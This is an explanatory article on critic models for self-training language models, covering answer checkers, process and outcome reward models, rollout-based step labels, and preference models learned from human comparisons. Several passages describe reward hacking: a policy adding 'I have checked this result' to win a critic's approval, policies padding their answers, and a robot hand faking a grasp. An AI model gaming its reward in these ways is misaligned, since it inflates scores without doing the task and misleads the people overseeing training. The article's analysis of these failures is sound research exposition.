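# Critic Models for Self-Training in Mathematics, and the Problem of Subjective Feedback in Language Tasks

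## What a critic does when a model trains on its own answers

Self-training improves a language model by training it on text it has written itself. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities, so ten tries at one question can produce ten different answers. If developers can pick out the better ones and train the model on them, it will give answers of that kind more often. Self-training is appealing partly because the alternatives have limits. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that human labels can be prohibitively expensive, and that borrowing labels from a stronger model fails when the model being trained is already at the frontier.

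A critic can pick out the answers that the model trains on. The critic is a learned model that scores or comments on what another model writes, though sometimes it is the same model with different instructions.

### One round of self-training

In each round of training, developers give a question to the policy, the language model being trained, and it writes several solutions. A critic or a program scores them. Developers then fine-tune the policy on the solutions that scored well, adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that set its probabilities) to make those solutions more likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

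The simplest version of the last step discards every solution that scores below a threshold. The reinforcement-learning version keeps every solution but gives higher-scoring ones more weight. Song and colleagues write the weight as exp(*s*/β), where *s* is the score and β is a number the developers choose. With β = 1, one extra point of score multiplies the weight by about 2.7. Either way, a round can help only if the sampled solutions differ in quality, the scores carry some information about which are better, and fine-tuning passes that quality on to the policy.

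In mathematics, a program called an answer checker can do the scoring instead of a critic, by comparing the final answer with a known correct one. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, a page on a set of competition problems, describes three ways to compare them. Simple text rules can treat two spellings of the same fraction as equal, an algebra package can match 5/2 with 2.5, and a language model can compare the two answers directly. The last method has become very reliable. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) replaced their algebra-based checker with a language model in August 2026, and the new checker agreed with the true label on 99.65% of earlier responses. However, the checker is given the correct answer, while a critic usually has to judge without it.

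### Three kinds of critic and one wrong step

Take a short word problem. Lena buys a coat for $80 and a scarf for $20. The shop takes 10 percent off the whole bill, and she then uses a $5 voucher. How much does she pay? Suppose the policy writes this:

1. The coat and the scarf cost 80 + 20 = 100 dollars.
2. Ten percent off means ten dollars off, whatever the bill, so the bill is now 100 − 10 = 90 dollars.
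3. The voucher brings it down to 90 − 5 = 85 dollars.

The answer, $85, is right. Step 2 is wrong, because its rule works only for a bill of exactly $100. For a bill of $60, it gives $50 instead of the correct $54.

Three kinds of critic could score this solution, and they differ in how much of it they score and in what the score means. One depends on rollouts, which are continuations that a model samples from a partial solution through to the end.

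| Scorer | What it scores | What it should return here |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer, against the known one | Accept |
| Value function | A partial solution, for the chance that the policy will finish it correctly | A high score after every step |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Each step, for whether it is correct | Pass step 1, fail step 2 |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | The finished solution as a whole | Depends on its training labels |

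If we sample ten rollouts from the end of step 2, perhaps nine will end at 85, because the $90 already written down is correct. The value function's high score of 0.9 is then exactly right as a forecast, but it doesn't indicate that the rule is false.

The ORM's score for this solution depends on what its training labels meant. If people marked whole solutions for sound reasoning, the score should be low. If the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, the score should be high, because the ORM has learned to predict the answer checker's result.

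Even the PRM's verdict depends on a labelling convention and on where its training labels came from. The arithmetic in step 3 is fine, but Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong in *Hard2Verify*, a test of critics on olympiad-level solutions, so step 3 fails too under their rule. They also complain that PRMs in practice measure only whether a step *could* lead to a correct final answer. A PRM whose step labels came from rollouts, a common substitute for human labels, would pass step 2, as the value function does here.

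*Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses all three kinds of critic in AlphaLLM, a system that searches for good solutions and trains the policy on them.

### Counting a critic's mistakes

Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions, 60 of them right, and a critic accepts 45 of the right solutions and 5 of the wrong ones. The 5 wrong solutions it accepted are false accepts, and the 15 right solutions it rejected are false rejections. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, here 45 of 50, or 90 percent. Recall is the share of right solutions that the critic accepts, here 45 of 60, or 75 percent.

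When a critic rejects a correct solution, developers lose a good training example but can often sample another. If it accepts an incorrect one, fine-tuning on that solution makes the policy more likely to write the same thing again.

Precision also depends on how often the policy is right. On harder questions, the policy might get only 20 solutions in 100 right. If the same critic still accepts three quarters of the right solutions and one eighth of the wrong ones, it accepts 15 right and 10 wrong, and precision drops to 60 percent.

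Real critics' error rates change with the material they grade, mostly in unhelpful ways. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The critics accepted fewer of the right solutions on harder problems, and they accepted wrong solutions more often when these came from strong models than from weak ones. A policy that improves with each round of self-training should therefore leave errors that are harder to catch.

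Weak critics tend to accept too many wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues found that the worst of their critics marked nearly every step as correct. Such a critic has almost perfect recall, but its precision is no better than the policy's own accuracy, so developers would do about as well training on everything without it.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

The case for critics is that people and machines can often recognise a good solution more easily than they can write one. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking them only takes multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about longer arguments by picturing a map of possible deductions. The writer has to find an unbroken route from the problem to the answer, while the critic only has to check each step of a route already found.

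Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. Song and colleagues measure it by filtering the policy's solutions with the critic, then subtracting the policy's original accuracy from the accuracy of the solutions that remain. In the example with 60 right solutions, the gap is 90 − 60 = 30 points. They also show that one round improves the policy by at least the gap, less whatever fine-tuning fails to carry over. The training data can contain many errors even when the gap is large. With the harder questions, the gap grows to 40 points, but two in five accepted solutions are wrong.

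In experiments from 2024, models of up to 72 billion parameters graded their own output. The scores are now out of date, but the results still suggest when a model can benefit from grading its own answers. One test used 288 small sudoku puzzles, which suit the question because checking a filled grid takes far less work than filling it. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its attempts by its own verdicts raised that to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing, which suggests that checking may be too hard for a model even when it is easier than solving.

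On trivia questions the gap stayed under one point at every model size, which Song and colleagues attribute to a model either having encountered the fact or not. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, and each model learned to confirm a fact before it could produce it. This seems to conflict with the trivia result, but the two are probably compatible. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model a candidate answer from outside. In self-training the policy generates the candidates, and a policy that cannot yet produce a fact will rarely generate the right answer to check.

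Newer evidence from difficult mathematics is weaker than it looks. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each grade its own competition solutions step by step. On nearly every problem, the model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a critic that passed every step would agree with the human graders on exactly the steps that were right, so its grading score would equal the share of steps written correctly. A model needs only a little skill at spotting errors to exceed that score.

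When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school word problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The policy's answers also became less varied. The researchers suspect this happened because the critic could not recognise rare but correct solutions, which then dropped out of the training data.

### When the policy learns the critic's weak spot

All these counts describe a critic at one moment, but training changes the solutions it has to score. For example, the critic with 90 percent precision might accept nine in ten solutions that end with "I have checked this result", whether or not they are right. A policy that learns to add this phrase to every solution can raise its acceptances from 50 in 100 to 90 in 100 while still getting only 60 right. About 54 of the 90 accepted solutions will be right, so the critic's precision falls to 60 percent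 and no longer exceeds the policy's own accuracy.

This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the intended task better. It requires no intention to deceive, because fine-tuning makes whatever scored well more likely, and the phrase scored well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking among the risks of training with less human oversight and describes the scores of learned critics as "proxies for the intended objective".

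### Go, school mathematics and the essay

Developers must trust a critic more when they have less to check it against. In the board game Go, the rules decide who won, and a program can determine the result from the final position. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals from 2016, used a learned estimate of who was ahead, but finished games could always correct that estimate. Tian and colleagues list this unambiguous feedback as one of three reasons for AlphaGo's success, and they contrast it with language tasks, where feedback is "often subjective and nuanced".

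In school mathematics, an answer key can check only the final answer, not the reasoning, so Lena's $85 passes the answer checker even though the solution uses a false rule. Two sets of problems from 2021 have served as the standard tests. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems much like Lena's, and MATH contains 12,500 problems from secondary-school competitions. Current models have largely solved both. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first score above 90% on GSM8K to about three years after its release, and a nearly perfect score on MATH to December 2024. Dekoninck and colleagues have since moved on to questions from new research papers, and on their September 2026 set GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer 91.5% of the time.

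A solution can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. If the whole argument is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step. This is harder for general-purpose models, and the best score on the formal-proof questions that Dekoninck and colleagues set in the same month was 47.2%. Ordinary mathematical prose has the advantage that an error can be proved with what Marro and colleagues call a "witness", a small piece of evidence that someone can check without going through the entire solution. The $60 bill is a witness against step 2. Two people who disagree about a step therefore have a way to settle it even when no program can verify the reasoning.

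An essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars has no answer key for its conclusion. Good essays can argue either side, and readers who accept the same facts may still rank them differently. There is usually no counterexample that would show a dull paragraph to be wrong, and Marro and colleagues say that subjective evaluation lacks witnesses of this kind. Judging may still be easier than writing here. Davidson and colleagues observe that people recognise great prose they could never produce, and that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own. But they also note that such work is hard to measure objectively, so nobody can calculate the gap by subtraction, as they can for word problems. Precision and recall have the same problem, because both require a count of the right answers. Developers can instead measure how often an essay critic agrees with the particular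 readers they asked.

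## 2021 to 2023: from human step labels to labels made by rollouts

In October 2021 OpenAI released the GSM8K word problems together with a critic that graded solutions to them. The problems take two to eight steps, and an error in one step can ruin the rest of the solution. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) notes that a language model writing a solution from start to finish has no way to correct its own errors. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the 7,500 training problems and estimated by extrapolation that a model would need about 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems by fine-tuning alone.

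### An outcome critic that picks from a hundred solutions

Their alternative was to sample many solutions and use a critic to choose one. They fine-tuned a policy briefly, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second language model, the critic, to predict those marks. For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions from the policy and returned the one the critic scored highest. Researchers call this reranking, or best-of-*N*, where *N* is the number of solutions.

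With the critic's help, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion. OpenAI's system still scored only 55% on a set of problems where a small sample of nine- to twelve-year-olds scored 60%. The extrapolation to 10^16 parameters held for about two years, until *TinyGSM* (2023) used synthetic training problems to bring a model of 1.3 billion parameters to 68.2%, and a critic to raise that to 81.5%.

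Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as the policy wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the critic scores above the correct ones, and reranking will select it. A large policy with a small critic did much better than a small policy with a large critic, which made them suspect that the critic often relied on rough cues and did little checking.

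Their critic gave a score after every token (a small piece of text), not only at the end, so each partial solution took its label from the final answer of the one full solution it came from. This made the critic a value function as well as an outcome reward model, and it eventually beat a version that scored only finished solutions. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in the labels, which counted a solution as right even if it reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

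### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured how often that happens on GSM8K. They reported two error rates for each system. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

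In one of their examples, a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the policy has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but it multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

The training labels for a step critic came from annotators, who saw a problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before that point counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. About a fifth of the data was discarded because annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

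The table gives six of their systems, all built on the same 70-billion-parameter model and choosing from 96 sampled solutions. "Own solutions" means that the policy trained on its own output, filtered to keep either solutions with the right answer or those an outcome critic scored highest.

| What the policy trained on | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
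| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome critic | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome critic | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step critic | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions that an outcome critic preferred | Outcome critic | 13.8% | 5.5% |

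The two systems that used majority vote made about the same number of final-answer errors, but the one that learned from its own right answers had a much higher reasoning error. This is to be expected from an answer checker, because it can't distinguish the face-mask solution from a good one.

More surprisingly, reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome critic replaced the answer checker as the filter for training data, even though the critic had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is simpler for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing. They also warn that the result may not hold in other subjects, because in school mathematics a wrong step rarely leads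 to the right answer, so final answers carry a good deal of information about the steps.

The reasoning-error figures are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 22.8% if one rater were enough. A gap as small as 4.4% against 3.5% is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference. On this evidence, nearly ten thousand human step labels gave almost no benefit beyond what an outcome critic already provided.

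### Eight hundred thousand step labels

OpenAI then used harder problems, a stronger model and about eighty times as many labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in May 2023, used the MATH competition problems and models built on GPT-4. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training data. The remaining 500 became a standard test called MATH500.

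As far as possible, they gave labellers what they call convincing wrong-answer solutions, which the current step critic rated highly although the final answer was wrong. The critic must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were sure to correct a mistake. In a smaller simulation, one label on solutions chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones.

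A step critic scores each step, but reranking needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together. If each score is treated as the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, so a long solution needs step scores very close to 1 to get a high overall score.

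The policy wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. Majority vote solved 69.6% of the problems, the outcome critic 72.4% and the step critic 78.2%. The step critic's lead grew with the number of solutions, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' critic started to lose accuracy after 400 solutions.

This comparison of the two kinds of label was not fair, because the outcome critic had trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times larger and chosen at random. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which the large step critic took the place of the human labellers. They trained small critics on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large critic's verdict on each step, its verdict on the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. The critics trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large critic's whole-solution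 verdicts also did better than those trained on the answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large critic's better handling of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Step labels thus seem to work better both because they don't reward lucky answers and because they show where a solution goes wrong.

On recent exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and two mathematics competitions, the step critic chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome critic and 61.3% for majority vote. The outcome critic did worse than majority vote on each of the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

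Lightman and colleagues changed the problems, the base model and the amount of feedback all at once, so their results can't show why step labels mattered so much here when they had mattered so little on GSM8K. Solution length is plausibly part of the reason, since knowing that a three-step solution failed already narrows down the error quite well. Lightman and colleagues also used their critics only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left the policy untrained, so the experiment didn't test whether a policy could learn from step scores without exploiting them.

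PRM800K stayed in use longer than the models it was made for. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), human step labels of this kind later served as benchmarks and as seed data for automated methods.

### Rollouts in place of labellers

In December 2023 a group that included researchers at DeepSeek removed the step labellers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. That definition lets a program do the labelling:

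1. Take a solution written by a model and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model, which they call the completer, finish the solution *N* separate times. Each attempt is a rollout.
3. Compare each rollout's final answer with the known one, and count the matches. Call that number *c*.

They considered two ways of turning the count into a label:

- soft label = *c* / *N*
- hard label = 1 if *c* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

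The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, while the hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used *N* = 8 rollouts per step and a 7-billion-parameter completer to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

Lena's shopping bill shows what these labels measure. The bill is $100 before the 10 percent discount and the $5 voucher, so the known answer is 85. Suppose a completer writes eight rollouts from each of the following steps. The first step opens the solution, and the other two are alternative ways to continue from it.

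| Step | Sound? | Rollouts that reach 85 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coat and the scarf cost 100 dollars. | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ten percent of 100 is 10, so the bill is now 110 dollars. | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ten percent off means ten dollars off, whatever the bill, so the bill is now 90 dollars. | No | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |

After the sound opening step, two rollouts go wrong, perhaps by applying the voucher before the discount and getting $85.50. After the second step, two rollouts backtrack to $100, because a discount can't raise the bill, and finish correctly. The hard label is 1 for both steps, so a critic trained on it will learn to accept the $110 bill. The soft labels differ, at 0.75 for the sound step and 0.25 for the faulty one.

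However, the soft label fails on the third step, the false rule from Lena's original solution. Because the $90 is correct, seven of the eight rollouts succeed, and the step scores higher than the sound opening step. A rollout label measures the chance that the completer will reach the known answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. Incorrect steps usually score lower, because most errors make the right answer harder to reach, but a step can still score high if its error is easy to repair or doesn't affect the numbers. A sound step in a very hard problem can also get 0 under both labels, if the completer fails all eight times.

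### How many rollouts?

More rollouts ought to give better labels, and for soft labels they do. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 0.25, the soft label typically lands within about 0.15 of the truth, and the error shrinks as *N* grows. Hard labels behave differently. If each rollout from a faulty step has a chance *q* of recovering, the probability that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

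1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *q* = 0.25, this is 68% for four rollouts, 90% for eight and 99% for sixteen. Adding rollouts makes the hard label more likely to accept faulty steps but less likely to reject sound steps that the completer rarely finishes correctly, so no choice of *N* fixes both problems. If only one rollout in ten succeeds from a sound step, the label is wrongly 0 about 66% of the time with four rollouts and 43% with eight.

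Wang and colleagues saw this trade-off when they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared the marks with rollout labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer. Hard labels were right 86% of the time at *N* = 4 and became less accurate with more rollouts, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human marks. Larger completers gave better labels, and one that had not seen the questions in training gave clearly worse ones.

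They nevertheless trained their critic on hard labels, because a language model can learn to write one of two marker words after each step without any change to its design. They found no substantial difference in reranking between critics trained on the two kinds of label. The choice mattered more in a later experiment at Google, which tested how well critics classified individual steps. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that accuracy was 70.1% with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. These results are compatible because reranking is a lenient test of a step critic, which can misjudge many steps and still rank whole solutions tolerably well.

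Rollout labels are in one respect closer to Cobbe and colleagues' method than to PRM800K. Cobbe and colleagues labelled every partial solution by whether the full solution reached the correct answer, which in effect used a single rollout. *Math-Shepherd* uses eight, which makes the estimate less noisy, but the soft label still estimates a value function, even though the critic trained on such labels is called a process reward model.

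Rollout labels remain in use, with some refinements. AlphaLLM adopted them in April 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen team published an audit of their use in mathematics in 2025. In October 2026, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* applied them to writing software tests and judged each step mainly by comparing its success rate with the previous step's. On Lena's bill, this method would catch the $110, where the rate drops from 0.75 to 0.25, but it would still pass the false rule, where the rate goes up. People inspected 450 of the project's labels and corrected 46, or about 10%.

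### What the labels bought

Wang and colleagues first tested their step critic, *Math-Shepherd*, on reranking 256 solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its weakest step. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, majority vote solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems, an outcome critic 91.8% and *Math-Shepherd* 93.2%. On MATH500 the figures were 39.4%, 40.4% and 44.5%. The step critic's advantage over the outcome critic was again larger on the harder problems, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be because GSM8K solutions are shorter.

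Wang and colleagues also compared their labels with the human labels in PRM800K. On MATH, the critic trained on rollout labels did better than one trained on the human labels. They give two explanations for this. The rollout dataset was four times larger, and PRM800K's labels describe solutions by GPT-4, which look different from the open-model solutions the critic had to grade. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that rollouts label steps better than people do, and Wang and colleagues leave a proper comparison to future work.

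The second test trained the policy on the critic's scores, which Lightman and colleagues had not attempted. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much each update changes the policy. An outcome critic gives one reward at the end of a solution, while the step critic gives one after every step. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model started at 77.9% on GSM8K and 28.6% on MATH. Fine-tuning on its own correct answers raised these scores to 79.0% and 29.9%. PPO reached 81.8% and 31.3% with an outcome critic, and 84.1% and 33.0% with the step critic.

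A policy could therefore learn from rollout labels, at least for one round, but the training also made the critic less useful. Before training, reranking the Mistral model's solutions to MATH500 with the step critic gave 37.3% accuracy, against 35.1% for majority vote. Afterwards, the critic alone gave 41.1% and majority vote 42.3%. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores still helped a little, giving 43.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original critic was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. The policy may instead have learned to write steps that this critic overrates. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because both predict the same drop.

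### Finding the first error by halving

Labeling steps with rollouts costs less than paying people, but it still takes a lot of compute. At *N* = 8 rollouts per step, an eight-step solution needs 64 rollouts, each a new completion generated by a language model. In June 2024, Luo and colleagues reduced the compute needed with OmegaPRM. The algorithm builds on an observation in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a step critic can learn well enough from labels that stop at the first error. OmegaPRM therefore only needs to find that error, which doesn't require testing every step.

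For example, an eight-step solution might have a wrong final answer and its first error in step 7. The algorithm runs eight rollouts from the end of step 4. Some reach the known answer, so it treats steps 1 to 4 as correct and searches the remaining steps. Some of the next eight rollouts, from the end of step 6, also succeed. None of the eight from the end of step 7 do, so the algorithm identifies step 7 as the first error after three tests and 24 rollouts. In general, with *k* rollouts per test and *M* steps, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*.

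Like the hard label, the search treats every step before a successful rollout as correct. If step 3 wrongly gave $110 and a single rollout from step 4 still reached the right answer, the algorithm would look for the error in the wrong half of the solution. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by first making 32 attempts at each question. They dropped questions that the policy always got right, since it could probably recover from a faulty step there, and questions that it never got right, where even sound steps would look bad. They say that noise in the labels can't be removed completely.

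OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts. A failed rollout from a promising partial solution is a new solution containing an error, which the algorithm can search for next. It stores the rollouts as branches of a tree and gives priority to failures that begin from a point where most rollouts succeed. These resemble the convincing wrong answers that OpenAI's labellers saw, because the policy has made a mistake where it usually does well. With the same amount of computation, testing every step produced 200,000 labelled examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Luo and colleagues cut solutions into about 16 pieces, so halving reduces the work by only roughly a factor of four, and most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

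The gain in accuracy was much smaller than the gain in efficiency. Luo and colleagues trained a critic on 1.5 million of the examples and used its scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions. They report that this raised the score of a version of Google's Gemini Pro on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%. An ordinary majority vote among 64 solutions already reached 67.2%, so the critic added 2.2 percentage points, or 11 problems out of 500. Critics trained on PRM800K and on the *Math-Shepherd* data scored 67.6% and 67.2%, about the same as majority vote. The gain was somewhat larger for the weaker Gemma 2 model, which scored 54.7% with majority vote and 58.2% with OmegaPRM.

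### The answer key is still human

*Math-Shepherd* and Luo and colleagues' method label steps automatically, but each rollout counts as a success or a failure only because somebody has already supplied the correct answer. The phrase "without human annotations" in *Math-Shepherd*'s subtitle is therefore true only of the step labels, as is Luo and colleagues' statement that their process runs without human intervention. Yang and colleagues make the same point about training on checked answers in general, where human influence remains in the target attached to each task.

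Producing the answer key for GSM8K was a large human project. Cobbe and colleagues hired contractors to write the problems and solutions, had other workers solve the problems again, and repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a further check of a sample, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement. A wrong answer in the key does more damage in rollout labelling than in a test, because it leads to a wrong label on every step of every solution to that problem, and extra rollouts will not reveal the error.

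Some methods label steps without relying on where the steps lead. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that trains step critics with formal verification tools instead of human annotators. Such a tool could reject the rule in Lena's solution even though her answer of $85 is correct, if someone can state the step formally.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that OmegaPRM has to be given both the question and the correct answer, unlike AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from games against itself. OmegaPRM therefore works only for tasks that come with such pairs, and they say it would need adapting for open-ended ones. Eight rollouts from the second paragraph of an essay would produce eight essays, with no known answer to compare them to.

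## 2017 to early 2024: learning a reward for open-ended language from people and from models

When there is no known answer, developers can ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train a critic to predict the choice. The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used comparisons because people found them easier than numerical scores in some tasks. A critic learned to predict the choices while the robot trained on the critic's scores. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of people's time.

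OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They trained a 6-billion-parameter critic on the rankings, then used PPO to train the policy on the critic's scores. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues caution that this training aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

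Such preferences are hard to turn into a score for how good a summary, a story or a piece of advice is. Many different answers can be acceptable, people disagree about which is best, and the qualities they prefer are only partly the ones developers want.

### Many acceptable answers

Most requests to a chatbot are open-ended, more like the essay on closing the main street than Lena's shopping bill. About 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's dataset asked for open-ended writing or ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large sample of short English requests to GPT-4 and found that 26,070 had many valid answers and 8,817 did not.

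A critic still has to score every answer, and if it scores two equally good essays differently, training will push the policy towards one of them for no good reason. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses. The scores of critics and judges (language models that grade open-ended text) tracked the average human rating less well when the responses were similar in quality. Some of this drop is inevitable, because any imperfect scorer does worse once the obviously good and bad responses are removed. But a well-trained policy mostly produces responses of similar quality, so these are the comparisons that matter in later rounds.

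A critic that keeps favouring one kind of good answer could also make a model's writing less varied. Jiang and colleagues found that 25 models gave similar answers to the same prompts, but didn't establish the cause. Most of the models' metaphors about time, for example, involved a river or a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that time was one of the least varied topics and that nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be.

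### How often people agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. A second group, who had produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. In an earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Later figures are similar. *HREF* (2024) reports an average of 67.0% over 11 kinds of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%, and *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on a sample of 300 pairs.

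An average agreement rate like 73% can arise in very different ways. Every pair of responses might divide raters 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Or raters might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. A critic that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater 84% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. InstructGPT's critic reached 72.4%, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much room it had to improve.

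Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at individual raters' choices in two datasets. After setting aside slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The amount of detail played a part in more of these disagreements (38% and 44%) than errors in the responses did (14% and 24%). When one person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. Three of the researchers classified the causes by hand and agreed with one another only moderately, so the percentages for causes are approximate.

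More raters would give a better estimate of how people divide over the necklace answers, but wouldn't end the disagreement. Replacing people with models wouldn't settle it either. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which shows that they have similar preferences but not that those preferences are right.

### What wins a comparison

Even unanimous raters can reward the wrong thing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also explain that if longer answers are always better in a critic's training data, the critic may learn that length itself is good. A policy can then keep adding text long after it stops helping. They had seen policies in InstructGPT's setting write very long answers when short ones would have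 been better.

Confidence can raise an answer's score in the same way. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, paired good answers on law, policy and compliance with altered versions of about the same length. Some alterations removed appropriate caveats, while others added false authority or left out a necessary part of the reasoning. When caveats were removed, the best of eight open critics scored the original higher in 77% of pairs, and the worst in only 21%. The largest critic, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than two much smaller ones. These results are only indirect evidence about people, because a critic can pick up a bias that its raters didn't have.

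Raters may also misjudge what the user wanted. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts written by other people, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what those people intended.

### Turning choices into scores

The standard way to learn from these comparisons is a preference model, a critic whose scores predict which of two answers a rater will choose. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, then

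P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, it is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Training adjusts the critic to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

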